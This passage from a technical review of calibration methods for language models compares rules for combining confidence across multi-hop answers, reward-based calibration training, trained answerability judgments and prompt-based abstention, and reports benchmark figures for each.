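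The method fails when a model repeats the same wrong fact in every reply. Ishii and colleagues examined 90 wrong triplets that appeared in all ten replies. In 49% the model had a number slightly off, such as 1873 for 1871, and in 38% it had confused similar names. A slightly wrong number is harmless when the question asks which of two events came first, but it ruins the answer when the number is the bridge entity. For example, a birth year that is off by one can point to a year with no Olympic Games.

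### Combining the scores

A composed answer needs one confidence score that combines the scores of its parts. Ishii and colleagues used the minimum and found it slightly better than the average, but they did not try the product. The table compares the product with the two bounds from the first section, which are the minimum and one minus the sum of the parts' doubts.

| Rule | Two facts at 90% | Five facts at 90% | Exact if |
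|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.90 | errors always occur together |
| Product | 0.81 | 0.59 | errors are independent |
| One minus the summed doubts | 0.80 | 0.50 | errors never occur together |

The minimum ignores the length of the chain, which suits a search for the weakest link better than an estimate for the whole. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, compared it with the product directly. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters to state its confidence in each step of a mathematical solution, combined those numbers into a single p, and rewarded the model with

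R = 2p·v − p²

where v is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the true chance of a right answer is q, the expected reward is 2pq − p², or q² − (p − q)², which is greatest when p = q. Honest confidence therefore earns the most.

On 100 very hard problems, the model trained with the product of its step confidences was better calibrated on whole answers than the model trained with their minimum, with an error of 0.166 against 0.220. The model trained with the minimum was better calibrated on single steps, with an error of 0.258 against 0.311. Wu and colleagues explain this with a wrong ten-step solution in which the model gives every step 80% confidence. The product is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, which is sensible for the whole solution, so training doesn't push the model to lower its inflated confidence in each step. With the minimum, at least one step has to drop to 11% to give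 the same overall confidence.

*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) reports a similar result for AI agents. On the EnterpriseOps-Gym test, multiplying the confidences in the individual claims gave the lowest calibration error of the rules compared, and subtracting the summed doubts from one also did well.

Neither test used composed factual questions. The closest evidence comes from Matta and colleagues, who compared a model's confidence in a two-hop question with the product of its confidence in the two hops. With confidence measured as agreement among 16 answers, the two differed by 0.257 on average. With stated confidence they differed by only 0.060, but this isn't evidence of good judgment, because the model rated nearly everything close to 1, so the products were also close to 1. Matta and colleagues did not test whether the product or the model's confidence in the whole question was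 closer to the model's accuracy.

When an answer includes written steps, the product is the better default, perhaps raised a little if the facts concern the same subject. When an answer is given immediately, without written steps, none of the three rules in the table is safe, because they all leave out c.

### Training the judgment itself

The methods so far work on the model's outputs. Fu and colleagues, whose yes/no measure J appeared in the first section, instead train the model to judge whether it can answer. They were responding to a problem with ordinary fine-tuning on trivia questions. It helped all seven models they tested answer more questions correctly, but in six of them J became worse at separating questions the model could answer from those it couldn't. The largest fall was in Qwen2.5-3B, where J's AUROC dropped from 0.739 to 0.519, close to chance. The other five falls were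 between 0.016 and 0.042, and two of those were in tiny models that were already near chance.

Their repair has three stages. First, the model answers each training question 32 times, and the researchers replace only the wrong words. If it writes "I think the author was Charlotte Brontë" about *Pride and Prejudice*, they change the name to Jane Austen and train on that name alone, saving copies of the model as they go. Next, they train a separate set of weights to answer "Can you answer this question correctly?" for every saved copy, with the right reply depending on what that copy can do. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to make the model reason briefly, judge whether it can answer, and then either answer or explain why it can't. The model earns 2 points for a right answer to a question it can answer, loses 2 for a wrong answer to one it can't, and loses 1 for declining a question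 it could have answered.

The table shows Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 trivia questions that it had not trained on.

| Stage | Accuracy | AUROC of J | Wrong answers it judged it could give | Right answers it judged it could not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.2% | 0.688 | 68% | 12% |
| After correcting wrong words | 67.9% | 0.603 | 60% | 28% |
| After training the judgment | 69.9% | 0.770 | 48% | 19% |
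| After reinforcement learning | 69.2% | 0.809 | 43% | 18% |

The improvement is large compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same facts, which cut accuracy on these questions to 54.6% and the AUROC to 0.519. It is more modest compared with the original model, and the trained model still marks as known 43% of the questions it gets wrong. EliCal, an existing method that trains a model to express its confidence, reached an AUROC of 0.810 on the original model with no new facts, though it lowered accuracy to 62.2%. The improvement was also smaller on other questions, with the AUROC rising only from 0.597 to 0.644 on WebQuestions.

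These sets all consist mainly of simple factual questions, and some of Fu and colleagues' checks suggest that the trained judgment would do poorly on composed ones. When they put a short, false but related sentence in front of 1,460 trivia questions, the average J rose from 0.60 to 0.77, while accuracy slipped from 40.8% to 39.7%. Familiar names in a composed question are also related material that does not supply the answer. In another check, on 1,149 questions that the model got wrong on all 16 attempts, the average J was 0.41 where the wrong answers varied most, but 0.81 where the model kept giving the same wrong answer.

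On 440 multi-step mathematics problems, J had an AUROC of 0.60 when the model judged from the problem alone and 0.91 when it judged after writing its full solution. A trained judgment may therefore be much more useful on composed questions if the model makes it after writing out the steps.

### What each method costs

Adding a prompt is the simplest way to make a model decline more often. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, ask the model to state its confidence, give it five principles such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence", and announce a score of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". With confidence p, answering earns p − (1 − p) on average, which beats 0.4 only when p is above 70%. On PopQA, a set of simple questions that includes many obscure entities, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of questions without the prompt and got 53% of those wrong.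 With the prompt, it answered 56% and got 36% of those wrong. Simply inviting the model to say "I don't know" made it much less selective, and it withheld more than half of the right answers.

The table compares the methods on a three-hop question. It assumes that someone has already written the sub-questions.

| Method | Model calls | Wrong answers caught | Right answers withheld | Model and questions |
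|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement, sub-questions together | 3 | about 60% | 16% | GPT-5.1, MuSiQue |
| Disagreement, one at a time | 6 | about 60% | 24% | GPT-5.1, MuSiQue |
| Evidence scores from ten replies | 10 | depends on the cutoff | depends on the cutoff | — |
| Trained judgment | 1 | 57% | 18% | Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA |
| Prompt with announced scores | 1 | 64% | 19% | GPT-5 mini, PopQA |

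The rates are similar, but the last two rows come from simple questions and different models, so they don't show that a single call does as well on composed questions. Lathkar's humility prompt, the nearest test of a prompt on composed questions, had no demonstrable effect. The trained judgment takes little compute to use, but training it took 160,000 sampled replies for 5,000 questions, and Fu and colleagues had to retrain it after each new batch of facts to keep it accurate. When GPT-5.1 answers the sub-questions one at a time, the disagreement method takes more compute and withholds more answers than the single prompt without catching more errors, so the single prompt is the better choice for that model.

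### Which failures each method catches

When a model lacks a component fact, every method can help as long as the model's guesses vary. Two routes to the answer will then tend to disagree, and the fact will score low across ten replies. Neither method works when the model has a firm false belief, because it keeps giving the same wrong answer. The trained judgment is aimed at missing facts, and the checks above show that it is also weak in this case.

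When a model has the facts but fails to combine them, its direct answer is wrong while the sub-questions lead to the right one, so disagreement between the two answers is the natural test. This works only if the model gives the direct answer without writing out steps. Evidence scores mostly prevent the failure instead of detecting it, because the model writes down the bridge entity before it answers. Nobody has tested the trained judgment or the announced scores on this failure, which is the one that familiar names are most likely to hide.

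Evidence scores are the best tool for detecting a right answer reached by a guess or a shortcut. Disagreement flags such an answer only if the sub-questions lead to a different one, as they did with the building in California, and error-detection scores then count the refusal as a mistake because the answer was right. A judgment trained on whether answers are right cannot separate luck from knowledge, since a lucky answer trains it to reply "yes".

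The evidence is thinnest for composed questions that have no answer, such as one about the host of the 1985 Olympics. Madhwal and colleagues' sub-question prompts tell the model to always answer, so it has to name some country, and the method declines only if asking the question directly gives a different one. Ishii and colleagues' prompt offers no way to decline either. Fu and colleagues included unanswerable questions, though not composed ones, in a test on the SelfAware dataset and counted any answer to them as wrong. Their training raised the AUROC on that test from 0.768 to 0.810, but it also made the model more confident, and the share of wrongly answered questions that it classified as beyond its ability fell from 90% to 70%.
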